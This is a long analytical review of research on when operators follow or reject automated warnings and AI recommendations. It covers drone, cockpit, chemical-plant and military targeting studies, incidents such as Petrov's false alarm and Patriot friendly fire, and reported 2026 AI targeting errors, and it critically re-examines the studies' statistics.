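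More use of automation was associated with better task scores, so accepting the prompts was probably sensible overall. It was not associated with lower workload ratings, perhaps because the aviators kept watching the automation. However, the study did not compare responses to good and bad prompts, so it doesn't show whether busy operators also become less able to recognize bad advice. Ranes and colleagues cite earlier research in which high workload made people complacent even about unreliable automation, and other research in which heavy demands made people switch it off because they felt vulnerable or less in control.

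### Complexity

In a complicated situation, operators have more reason to follow advice because the right answer is harder to work out alone, but also more reason to doubt it because the system may be outside the conditions its designers planned for. Caskade's students followed its collision-avoidance advice less often on hard problems than on easy ones, and they were right to, because the advice was wrong more often on the hard ones.

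In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, NASA researchers Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues studied complexity in a simulated wildfire. Ten certified drone pilots supervised four drones that were mapping the fire and the strips cleared by bulldozers. In half the trials, an automated assistant showed a mission-risk score from 0 to 100, coloured green, yellow or red, and sent a message when the score changed. Once the score reached 50, the assistant also recommended an action, such as sending a drone back to base. Pilots could type "why" to get the reasons.

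In the low-complexity trials, one drone's battery drained too quickly. In the high-complexity trials, the weather deteriorated around all four drones. Every pilot faced both problems, with and without the assistant.

| What the pilots did | Battery fault (low complexity) | Bad weather (high complexity) |
|---|---|---|
| Acted without the assistant | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Acted with the assistant | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
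| Followed the assistant's recommendation | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The remaining pilot acted before the assistant had recommended anything, so no pilot rejected its advice, and complexity could hardly have raised compliance further. Half the pilots previewed an action before carrying it out. The preview let them inspect the proposed response but did not necessarily test whether the danger was real.

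The labels "low" and "high" are also misleading about difficulty. Bad weather required one command to all four drones, while the battery fault required two actions, bringing the drone home and giving its route to another. More pilots noticed the weather than the battery fault without help. With help, they took an average of 33.5 seconds to deal with the weather, while the five whose times appear for the battery fault took 67.4 seconds to complete both actions. Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the two levels, and Dulchinos and colleagues accept that the complex version may not have been difficult enough.

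The assistant seems to have helped mainly by getting pilots to notice the problem. That is valuable, but it is different from persuading them to accept a particular solution once they have noticed. Response times with and without the assistant are also hard to compare, because they exclude pilots who never responded. In the battery trials without the assistant, eight of the ten pilots never did.

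Ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust did not differ significantly with and without the assistant. On the awareness questionnaire, pilots averaged 27.3 with it and 27.4 without it, although most had failed to notice the failing battery when working alone. Pilots who didn't know they had missed the problem couldn't lower their ratings to account for it. In a separate questionnaire, pilots agreed more strongly that the assisted station gave them enough awareness to handle unplanned events (4.7 against 4.0 out of 5). However, this was one of several questions and its p-value was 0.045, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

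A better test of complexity would include some wrong recommendations. If pilots followed nine out of ten recommendations in both a simple and a complicated emergency, but rejected the wrong one only in the simple emergency, their decisions would be worse in the complicated emergency even though their compliance rate was the same.

### The character of the task

Missions also differ in tone. A rescue is serious, while a museum tour is meant to be enjoyable, and people may expect a machine to behave accordingly. Goetz, Kiesler and Powers (2003), in *Matching Robot Appearance and Behavior to Tasks to Improve Human-Robot Cooperation*, compared two predictions. The positivity hypothesis is that people comply more with a cheerful, attractive robot whatever the task. The matching hypothesis is that they comply more when the robot's manner suits the task, so a serious robot should get more compliance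 when the task is serious, urgent or disagreeable.

In one experiment, a robot asked people to do physical exercises, speaking either playfully or seriously. They exercised for 53 seconds with the serious robot and 25 with the playful one. A further experiment added a more entertaining task, inventing recipes from differently flavoured jellybeans. People complied more with the playful robot on the jellybean task, but again complied more with the serious robot on the exercise.

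People in the exercise experiment rated the serious robot as smarter. If they simply obeyed whichever robot seemed more capable, they should have obeyed the serious one more on both tasks. The reversal fits the matching hypothesis better. But exercise and jellybean tasting differ in effort as well as in seriousness, and a cheerful voice may be especially annoying to someone who is out of breath.

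This study's task was very different from responding to a warning in a cockpit. Compliance meant continuing with something the robot had requested, so participants had no danger to assess and no false alarm to reject.

Later research on tone is mixed. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) cites two studies that found no significant difference between a playful and a factual tone when a robot tried to persuade people. As McClurg describes them, these studies varied only the tone, so they challenge the idea that one manner is generally more persuasive, but not the idea that the best manner depends on the task. A proper replication would have to test both manners with each of the two kinds of task.

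People's stated preferences about robots may not predict which robots they will obey. In another of their experiments, Goetz and colleagues showed people pictures of robot heads and asked which they would choose for particular jobs. People preferred humanlike heads for a museum guide or retail clerk and machinelike ones for a soldier or security guard, though the pattern was weaker for masculine heads than for feminine ones. Yet McClurg reports that Agrawal and Williams found people complied more often with a security robot when they perceived it as more humanlike.

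Even if the matching effect is real, it is hard to apply to a system that serves several purposes. Fakhr Hosseini, Hilliger and colleagues point out that designers can't use it to decide how a general-purpose robot should look. A voice is easier to change than a body, so an adviser could sound relaxed on a routine patrol and stern in an emergency. Operators would then probably learn to treat the stern voice as a warning, and overusing it would cause the same problem as overusing any other urgent signal.

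### When the whole mission changes

An operator who moves from a routine patrol to a dangerous one usually faces higher stakes, less time, more work and a less familiar situation. These changes can have opposite effects on compliance. The threshold for complying without checking rises when a needless action would do more harm, and falls when delay would. If a missed danger, a needless action and delay all become ten times as harmful, the threshold rises only from 40% to 49%. An experiment that compared the two patrols as a whole might therefore find almost no difference in compliance, even though the stakes and the harm from delay both had large effects.

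The warnings may also be more trustworthy on the dangerous patrol, because the same detector's warnings are correct more often where danger is more common. Operators would then probably comply more, even if they feel no more pressure and trust the system no more than before.

None of these studies separates all these influences. Wiczorek and Meyer kept the points and the accuracy of each system the same, but changed the colours along with the story. The NASA scenarios changed the number of drones in trouble, how noticeable the problem was and how many actions it required. Crossing two levels each of stakes, available time and familiarity would take eight versions of a task, all with equally accurate warnings. At 12 people per version, the study would need 96 operators, which is a lot to recruit if they must be trained pilots.

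## Military decisions about identification and force

Soldiers are at least as hard to recruit for experiments as pilots, and researchers cannot test their judgement with real missiles. The evidence on military decisions therefore comes from simulations, mostly with civilians, and from a few well-known incidents. An officer who accepts a false identification of a target as hostile may kill civilians or allies, and one who rejects a correct identification may leave people exposed to attack.

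### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission with 12 rounds. In each round, participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. A checkmark on a picture stood for enemies and a tilde for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say from memory which mark it had carried. They rated their confidence, heard a robot's opinion and answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

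The robot told participants that its software could process such images but could make mistakes. In fact, its advice was random, and it disagreed with the participant's first answer in half the rounds, regardless of who was right. Participants never found out whether their decisions were correct.

The first experiment had 135 students, who met either a life-sized robot or a projection of it. The second had 423 American adults online.

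| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed their answer after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Made the opposite decision about firing after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot's appearance mattered little. Students followed the projection as readily as the physical robot. Online participants changed their answers 65% of the time with a plain machine that showed its opinion in a text box and 68% of the time with the humanlike robot.

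We can estimate from these averages how often the robot talked people out of a correct answer:

share of correct first answers changed = ½ + (answers changed − final answers correct) / (2 × first answers correct)

This calculation implies that the students changed 53% of their correct answers and about 72% of their wrong ones, so they were somewhat better at resisting wrong advice than right advice. For the online group, it gives 70% of correct answers and 62% of wrong ones. That conflicts with Holbrook and colleagues' statistical model, in which people were more likely to change an answer if it was wrong, so the online averages warrant some caution.

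Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, arguing that participants might have concluded from so much disagreement that the robot was faulty. But participants who felt almost unable to do the task had little reason to conclude this. Someone who is right 55% of the time would disagree with a robot that is right 90% of the time in about 5.5 rounds out of 12. With the random robot, the figure was six. A student who knew that students were right 72% of the time would have expected only about four disagreements with the 90% robot. Participants may have misjudged their own ability as much as the robot's. Online participants rated the robot's skill at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and in both experiments the people who kept their answers had been more confident to begin with.

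Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, even though the instructions warned that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people in real life might be less easily swayed by bad advice to harm than by bad advice to refrain, but their evidence comes from a simulation in which a mistaken decision to fire killed nobody.

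The rate of about 60% is weak evidence of how often a drone crew would defer to an AI. The researchers tuned the task so that participants would feel neither certain nor lost, and participants had nothing to check the robot's advice against. The researchers acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedure and was not particularly stressful. Participants had unlimited time to answer, so the study tests imagined stakes without urgency. Because nobody received the same random advice from a person, the study cannot show that people defer to machines in particular.

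### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave future officers a task in which checking was possible. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point decided whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with time limits of 10 or 7 seconds and partly hidden aircraft.

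In eight of the nine conditions, the cadet gave a first answer, received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. In the ninth, the cadet received no advice. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing, and they separately randomized whether the advice was right.

The comparison group was 702 people from a 2022 survey that used the same task in nine countries. All were 25 or younger and had attended university.

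| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer, human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed answer, well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (adjusted estimate, easier rounds) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Elsewhere the paper gives overall switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, so the exact rates are uncertain, but cadets changed their answers less often than the public in both sets of figures.

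Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. Kahn and colleagues read this as good calibration, and trusting a better-tested system more is usually sensible outside the experiment. In the experiment, however, the description of testing did not indicate whether the advice was right, much like a harsher alarm tone that accompanies both true and false warnings.

The difference in skill makes the comparison harder to interpret. There were only two possible answers, so the public's score of 52% in the practice rounds was barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The adjusted estimate accounts for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

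Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. They conclude that algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice because it comes from a machine, was much more common than automation bias. But the 45% seems to include trials in which participants agreed with the AI. The cadets' figure is 229 out of 516 trials. They should have had about 524 easier rounds with AI advice in total (236 cadets, five rounds each, four conditions in nine), so the 516 apparently include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. If so, most of the 45% is not aversion, and the study can't show whether cadets are more or less averse to AI than other people.

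The same way of counting may understate the cadets' advantage over the public when the advice was wrong. The cadets' first answers were correct more often, so wrong advice contradicted them more often. If both groups were as accurate at first as they had been in practice, wrong advice overturned roughly one in ten of the cadets' correct answers and one in three of the public's.

The researchers did not train anyone or compare trained cadets with untrained ones, so they did not test whether the academy's training explains the cadets' results, although Defense One credited it in the headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*. Cadets scored almost twice as high as the public on knowledge of AI, but neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted who followed wrong advice once the analysis controlled for being a cadet. Cadets may differ because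 of how the academy selects them, because they cared more about a military task, or because they answered three years later, when AI tools were far more familiar. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Experiments on civilians may therefore exaggerate how often officers would follow wrong advice, perhaps by a factor of two. But military or professional experience offers no general protection, since virtually all the airline pilots described in the first section shut down an engine because of a false fire message. Compliance also depends on the task. In Holbrook and colleagues' memory task, students changed about half of their correct answers after random advice. In the aircraft task, where people could compare each feature with a guide, members of the public changed perhaps a third of theirs after wrong advice.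 Civilian estimates are probably most useful for comparing two versions of a system and least useful for predicting how often a trained crew will refuse a target.

### Petrov's false alarm

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning computer reported an American missile launch. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the warning was false and did not alert his superiors. He was right. Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that some people credit him with saving the world. In the usual account, Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than the handful of missiles the computer had reported.

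A simple calculation shows why the small number of missiles was a good reason to doubt the warning. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given night is one in 100,000, and the system gives a false warning once every 1,000 nights. Even if it never misses an attack, only about 1% of its warnings are true. If a fault is also 20 times as likely as a real attack to produce a warning of so few missiles, the probability of an attack falls to about 0.05%. Petrov already had this kind of evidence, so he could use it in the few minutes available without waiting for another sensor.

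Whether even a small probability of attack justified an alert depended on what Petrov's superiors would have done with it. If they had looked for confirmation, an alert would have done little harm and let someone else check the warning, but if they had launched, a false alert could have killed millions. By staying silent, Petrov was therefore also judging how his superiors would respond, and he took a great risk if he was wrong about the missiles.

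Petrov is also famous because he was right, so we can't infer from his case how often officers who overrule a system are right. Kahn and colleagues describe the opposite outcome in 1988, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

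### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026 CNN published Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their sources said that an intelligence report circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* summarizes CNN's sources' account of how an intelligence report misidentified a ship's cargo. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard intelligence report format, and officials treated it as ordinary intelligence. Four anonymous sources said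 the military moved towards intercepting the ship, and two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board while aircraft were already in the air.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* says that officials scrutinized the report only shortly before the planned operation, and then discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the identification was wrong. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but this is the source's opinion, since the operation never took place. CNN could not establish what the cargo was.

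Petrov rejected a warning immediately because it did not fit what he knew about nuclear war. The officials who stopped the operation seem to have accepted the report at first, then checked it and found out how it had been made. Checking was the better policy here because a boarding takes time to prepare, and a few hours spent confirming the cargo would probably have done little harm compared with a clash between two nuclear powers.

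Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, but on the narrow definition used here we would need to know whether the analyst ignored contrary information or could easily have found it. The commanders apparently didn't know that the report came from a chatbot, so they can hardly have favoured a machine's advice over other evidence. The standard format may have misled them by making a doubtful inference look like a document that people had already checked. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to report their uncertainty long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

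A defence official quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* declined to discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged operations but said the department was committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no joint guidelines for catching them.

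### Patriot batteries in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews deferred to their weapon system, with deadly results. The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks incoming missiles and aircraft and can engage them largely by itself. That March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later, SpaceNews reports, a battery locked on to an American F-16, and the following week another Patriot missile hit a US Navy fighter. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, the two shootdowns killed three people, and the F-16 responded to the lock-on by bombing a Patriot radar.

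According to MIT Technology Review, a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged the Patriot missile system a "substantial success" for shooting down eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth. But it also found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the army had trained operators to trust the system.

Such training makes sense against a heavy missile attack, when a crew has no time to check every track. It can be dangerous in a war like this one. Iraq fired few missiles and the coalition had many aircraft in the air, so a larger share of the system's missile warnings would have been false.

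The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of the Patriot's engagements, which fits two aircraft out of eleven targets. That figure covers only cases in which a missile was fired. It doesn't include how often crews rejected a false identification, so it doesn't measure how readily they deferred to the system.

Describing the crews simply as gullible is also unfair. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder, which should have identified the aircraft as friendly, and found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence within the rules. A 2017 report from CNAS, a Washington think tank, attributes the losses to a mix of human and machine failures. If the army tells its crews to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, a crew that does so is following orders. Kahn and colleagues also distinguish an operator's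 bias from a bad procedure. The two need different remedies, since teaching operators to be sceptical won't help much if the rules still require them to fire.

According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the task force thought the weakness behind the incidents was "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

### Whether human approval is enough

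Militaries now use AI to find and rank targets, and usually require a person to approve each strike. Those who consider this safeguard adequate can cite the Chinese ship, where officials caught the error, and argue that people caused the worst recent failures. On the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame people for the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI targeting project, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

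Critics reply that approval means little if the approving officer cannot realistically refuse. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the United States struck quickly, hitting more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or one every 86 seconds.

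That rate alone doesn't prove that reviews were hasty. Twenty reviewers working 12-hour shifts could give each of 1,000 targets about 14 minutes, and planners may have vetted many of the targets long before the war. We don't know how many people reviewed the list or how often they rejected a target. Experiments with deadlines don't settle it either, because people with 30 seconds per question accepted a chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people with no time limit.

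The lack of independent information may be a bigger problem than the lack of time. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates for the school came from outdated intelligence. An officer who checked the target against the same outdated records would have found a match, however long the check took. Blaming people for the strike therefore does little to show that human approval works, because if somebody approved the school as a target, that approval failed too.

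Much of this argument rests on claims that nobody has officially confirmed.

| Case | Reasonably well established | Alleged or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship | The Pentagon won't discuss specific reports | A chatbot's error led to preparations for a boarding (four anonymous sources) |
| School in Minab | The strike killed more than 150 people | Outdated data caused it; whether anyone checked the target; what part AI played |
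| Lavender, an Israeli targeting system | Israel used it in Gaza to help generate targets | Staff acted as a "rubber stamp" although up to 10% of its output was wrong |

The claims about Lavender come from the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the confidence level commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders made the important human decision before any individual approval, when they chose how many errors to tolerate.

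Keating reports that Palantir, the company behind the American targeting software Maven, has responded to the Minab strike with upgrades meant to make the system re-examine its intelligence before it recommends a target. This should reduce the number of wrong recommendations, but it may also make officers less vigilant. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If an upgrade cut wrong recommendations from 100 to 20 per 1,000, while the share that officers caught fell from 60% to 20%, wrong strikes would still fall from 40 to 16, but human approval would be a much weaker safeguard.

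## How distrust reduces acceptance

An officer who has seen a targeting system make many mistakes may reject its advice even when it is right. The usual explanation is that errors make operators distrust the system, so they turn down its advice. But errors can also reduce compliance without any distrust. Someone who completely trusts a forecast of a 10% chance of rain may still leave their umbrella at home. Similarly, an operator who knows that nine alarms in ten are false may ignore them because that is the best policy. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to measure trust as well as behaviour, but some of the most informative experiments on false alarms measured only behaviour.

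### The cry-wolf effect

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four experiments, with 256 students in total, on the cry-wolf effect, the fall in compliance after repeated false alarms. They used the simulated chemical plant described in the first section, where participants ordered chemicals while responding to alarms about containers. They also used the same five levels of alarm accuracy, from 10% to 90% true alarms, and the same 2 points won or lost on each container.

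In the first experiment, participants could not check the alarms. Its design closely matches that of an experiment Wiczorek and Manzey reported in 2010, and both had 56 participants, so it is probably the same experiment rather than an independent confirmation. The later paper also reports what individual participants did. They used very different strategies, which the group averages concealed.

In the three groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 of the 35 participants ignored more than 90% of them, three responded to practically all of them, and 16 responded to only some. The last 16 responded to 20% of alarms when 10% were true, 47% when 30% were true and 66% when 50% were true. When most alarms were false, they earned fewer points than they would have by ignoring every alarm. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these participants were reluctant to disregard alarms entirely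 and settled on a compromise.

The participants who ignored nearly all the alarms show the cry-wolf effect at its strongest, but they may not have distrusted the system. After a practice block, the researchers told all participants exactly how often the alarms would be true. Because most would be false, ignoring them was sensible and also left more time for ordering chemicals. The same behaviour would be dangerous in a plant where a missed fault does far more harm than a needless repair.

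### When operators can check

In the second experiment, 80 new participants could open a picture that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of the alarms were true, participants checked most of them instead of rejecting them, and nobody ignored more than 90%.

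Participants with the least reliable alarms also made the best decisions, responding correctly to 98% of alarms, compared with 87% for the group whose alarms were true 90% of the time. The latter group often repaired containers without checking, so it accepted some false alarms.

Manzey and colleagues call the frequent checking of unreliable alarms "over-checking" because it took time from the other task. In the three groups with the less reliable alarms, participants completed about 14 fewer orders per block than their counterparts in the first experiment, and so lost roughly 21 points. When 10% of alarms were true, a block contained about 42 alarms, of which four were true, and checking them all instead of ignoring them all would have gained about 17 points. When 30% were true, it would have gained about 56. The criticism therefore seems fair only for the least reliable alarms, and even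 there the participants lost little by checking.

Participants were also more willing to risk a needless repair than a missed fault, although either error would have lost them the same number of points. People whose alarms were true 90% of the time often accepted a 10% risk of a needless repair, but those whose alarms were true 10% of the time rarely accepted a 10% risk of missing a fault. They may have imagined that a missed fault would be worse in a real chemical plant.

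In a third experiment, with 60 participants, each check took about 14 seconds. This reduced checking only slightly, and three people ignored more than 80% of their alarms. In the fourth, another 60 participants had the quicker check but also a third task, exchanging coolant between tanks. The cry-wolf effect returned. The group whose alarms were true 10% of the time ignored most of them, and three of its 12 members ignored more than 90%. But participants whose alarms were true 70% of the time now complied with most of them immediately instead of checking.

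A heavier workload can thus reduce compliance with an unreliable system and increase it with a reliable one, because busy people check less and choose whichever response is more likely to be right. This may help explain why busy army aviators accepted more prompts in the study by Ranes and colleagues, where the automation was 70% or 90% reliable. The evidence from the chemical plant is not conclusive, however, because the researchers ran the low- and high-workload experiments separately, with 12 to 16 people per group, and the groups may have differed in ways other than workload.

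Misses affected behaviour too. When the share of green lights that were right fell from 98% to 93%, participants in the second experiment went from checking none of them to checking about 40%. Participants in the fourth experiment, who had more to do, checked only about 9% at the lower level. A few misses can therefore make people rely less on a system's all-clear signals, if they have time to check them.

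### Warnings at the wrong time

Accurate warnings can also lose operators' trust if they arrive too late. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) cites a driving-simulator study in which trust and compliance were poor when warnings came after the driver had begun to brake. Earlier warnings would give drivers more time but would probably include more false alarms, because the system would have to predict hazards that were still developing.

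In an experiment on warning timing, 46 young drivers watched short dashcam clips and pressed a key to show whether a hazard was on the left or the right. On average, they responded 77 milliseconds after the hazard began when a beep sounded half a second beforehand, and 289 milliseconds after it began when the beep sounded at the same moment. Even a beep a tenth of a second after the hazard began made them faster than no beep. The earliest beeps reduced accuracy by about three percentage points, though it stayed above 90%.

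Drivers can therefore benefit from warnings with imperfect timing. But every clip contained a hazard, so drivers had no reason to distrust the beep, and the experiment is better evidence about attention than about compliance. According to Song and Wolfe's review, evidence on false alarms in driving is mixed. Repeated false alarms reduce compliance, yet in several simulator studies drivers braked sooner with a system that had a false-alarm rate above 20% than with no system. Both findings can hold because a driver who ignores some warnings can still benefit from the rest.

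### Advice in a search for survivors

An operator who can examine a recommendation may reject it because it is bad, whatever they think of the system. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, studied this in a simulated rescue after a tornado. The 28 participants used drones to find survivors and bring them supplies, while the system suggested flight paths in sets of two to four. Good suggestions took a drone with supplies to survivors who needed them. Poor ones could take it outside the search area or through smoke. The researchers switched between good and poor suggestions every three minutes without telling the participants.

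Participants could open a set of suggestions and judge each one, or accept or reject the whole set unread. They opened 81% of the 841 sets, rejected 96 unread and accepted 23 unread. They therefore rejected about four in five of the sets they decided on unread. Distrust is one possible reason. Another is that if they accepted a set unread, the system chose one of its paths at random, which was risky even for someone who thought most of the paths were good.

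Participants who read the suggestions accepted good ones about 2.7 times as often as poor ones, so quality affected their decisions. But they accepted fewer good suggestions in missions that had started with poor ones. Acceptances averaged 0.25 and rejections 2.68 after a poor start, compared with 0.68 and 2.05 after a good one. Hartzler and colleagues do not state the units, but the rejection figures are too high to be proportions, so all four are probably counts per mission. If so, participants accepted about 9% of the good suggestions they responded to after a poor start and 25% after a good one.

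Hartzler and colleagues think that the early suggestions influenced how participants saw the later ones. That is plausible, but the timing of the good suggestions also differed. After a good start, they came in the first and third quarters of the mission. After a poor start, they came in the second and fourth, when participants may have had other uses for their drones. The system also calculated each path from the drone's position when the suggestion appeared, so if the participant accepted it later, the drone had to fly back to that position first. Rejecting a "good" suggestion could therefore have been sensible.

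Doubling the number of drones from four to eight, over an area about twice as large, changed neither trust nor responses to the advice. This seems to conflict with the chemical-plant experiments, but the extra drones may not have made the task demanding enough. Participants' average workload rating rose only from 51 to 57, and the difference was not quite statistically significant.

### Advice in an F-16 simulator

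In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) tested 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience. In an F-16 simulator, participants attacked enemy air defences with the help of four drones. On each of four missions, they judged whether each of five radar contacts was a real target or a decoy. The system combined the drones' sensor readings into a confidence score. Under the rules, a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could check the score against the individual drones' readings. After each decision, they learned whether they had been right.

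The advice was all good on one mission and all bad on another. On a third, three good recommendations came before two bad ones, and on the fourth, three bad ones came before two good ones. Trust, which participants rated from 1 to 5 during the missions, averaged 3.82 on the two missions that began with good advice and 2.37 on the two that began with bad advice. Compliance also differed strongly between missions and was higher on those that began with good advice.

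Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchored people's trust for the rest of a mission, and that a new mission reset it. But the missions that began well also had more good advice overall, with three or five good recommendations out of five, compared with two or none in the others. Someone who averaged all five would have produced a similar pattern. A better test would vary the order but keep the number of good recommendations the same. The search-and-rescue study did this, but it had a problem with timing that a new test would need to avoid.

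The paper is also inconsistent about which advice participants received. The main text gives the schedule described above, but a table lists only bad advice for the mission with the good start, and two good recommendations followed by three bad ones for the all-bad mission. The trust ratings make much more sense with the schedule in the text. If the table were correct, participants would have trusted the system more when all its advice was bad than when it began well, which would contradict the conclusion about first impressions.

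Good judgement would also lower compliance with bad advice. Participants had sensor data and feedback to help them, and an ideal operator would have followed every recommendation on the all-good mission and none on the all-bad one. But participants identified fewer contacts correctly on the missions that began with bad advice. On the all-bad mission, a wrong identification meant they had followed the system, so their errors there came from too much compliance rather than too much distrust.

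CAE USA, a company that develops military training technology, funded the F-16 study and employed both of its researchers. It also employed four of the five researchers on the search-and-rescue study. In both studies, the researchers set out to validate the live trust rating that participants gave during the missions, and they recommend it for future systems. They therefore have an interest in finding that the rating works, though some of their results are unfavourable to it.

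### How much trust explains

A correlation, r, shows roughly how closely trust and compliance are related. Its square is the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other. The table includes results for Caskade, the aid for avoiding collisions at sea that Pharmer and colleagues tested in two experiments.

| Task | Measure of trust | Correlation with compliance | Shared variation |
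|---|---|---|---|
| Caskade, experiment 1 | One question after the session | 0.45 | 20% |
| Caskade, experiment 2, confidence shown | One question after the session | 0.59 | 35% |
| Caskade, experiment 2, no confidence shown | One question after the session | 0.67 | 45% |
| F-16 missions | Questionnaire after each mission | 0.48 | 23% |
| F-16 missions | Live ratings | Positive but not significant | Not established |

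Even the highest of these correlations leaves more than half the variation in compliance unexplained. The correlations may also overstate how much trust influences compliance, because participants answered the questions about trust after making their decisions, and those who had often followed the advice may have inferred that they trusted it.

The F-16 correlation has another problem, because it combines missions with good advice and missions with bad advice. Suppose everyone rates their trust at 4 and complies 90% of the time when the advice is good, but rates it at 2 and complies 50% of the time when the advice is bad. Trust and compliance would correlate perfectly across all the missions, even if people complied less only because they could see that the advice was wrong.

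Trust ratings collected during the task avoid the problem of asking people afterwards, but they did not significantly predict compliance in the F-16 study. According to the paper's discussion section, however, both measures of trust were related to performance. In the search-and-rescue study, participants were more likely to accept advice unread when their latest trust rating was high. But the statistical test treated 749 responses from 28 people as independent, so the link could look more certain than it was if a few trusting people repeatedly accepted advice unread.

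A meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens (2024) suggests an even weaker connection. As Pharmer and colleagues summarize it, people who trusted a system more were not significantly more likely to depend on it. Changes in a system's reliability also affected trust more than twice as strongly as they affected dependence. Errors can therefore greatly reduce the trust people report in a system without changing their use of it nearly as much.

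Whether people follow an AI's first recommendation may predict their later compliance better than general questions about trust do. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, reanalysed three datasets in which a simulated robot advised people whether to wear protective gear in buildings. One dataset came from the experiment, described earlier, on the robot's explanations. The table shows how much more often people followed later advice if they had followed the robot's first recommendation.

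| People analysed | Difference in later compliance | Link with general disposition to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 198 online workers | 9 percentage points | None found |
| 49 West Point cadets | 4 percentage points | None found |
| 148 online workers | 12 percentage points | Higher disposition, lower compliance |

The questionnaire asked about trust in other people, such as whether most of them keep their promises. It didn't predict compliance, which is a reason not to use it for this purpose but is little evidence of how distrusting the robot affects compliance. A first choice isn't a pure measure of trust either, because a cautious person might put on the gear after a "danger" message even if they thought the robot was probably wrong.

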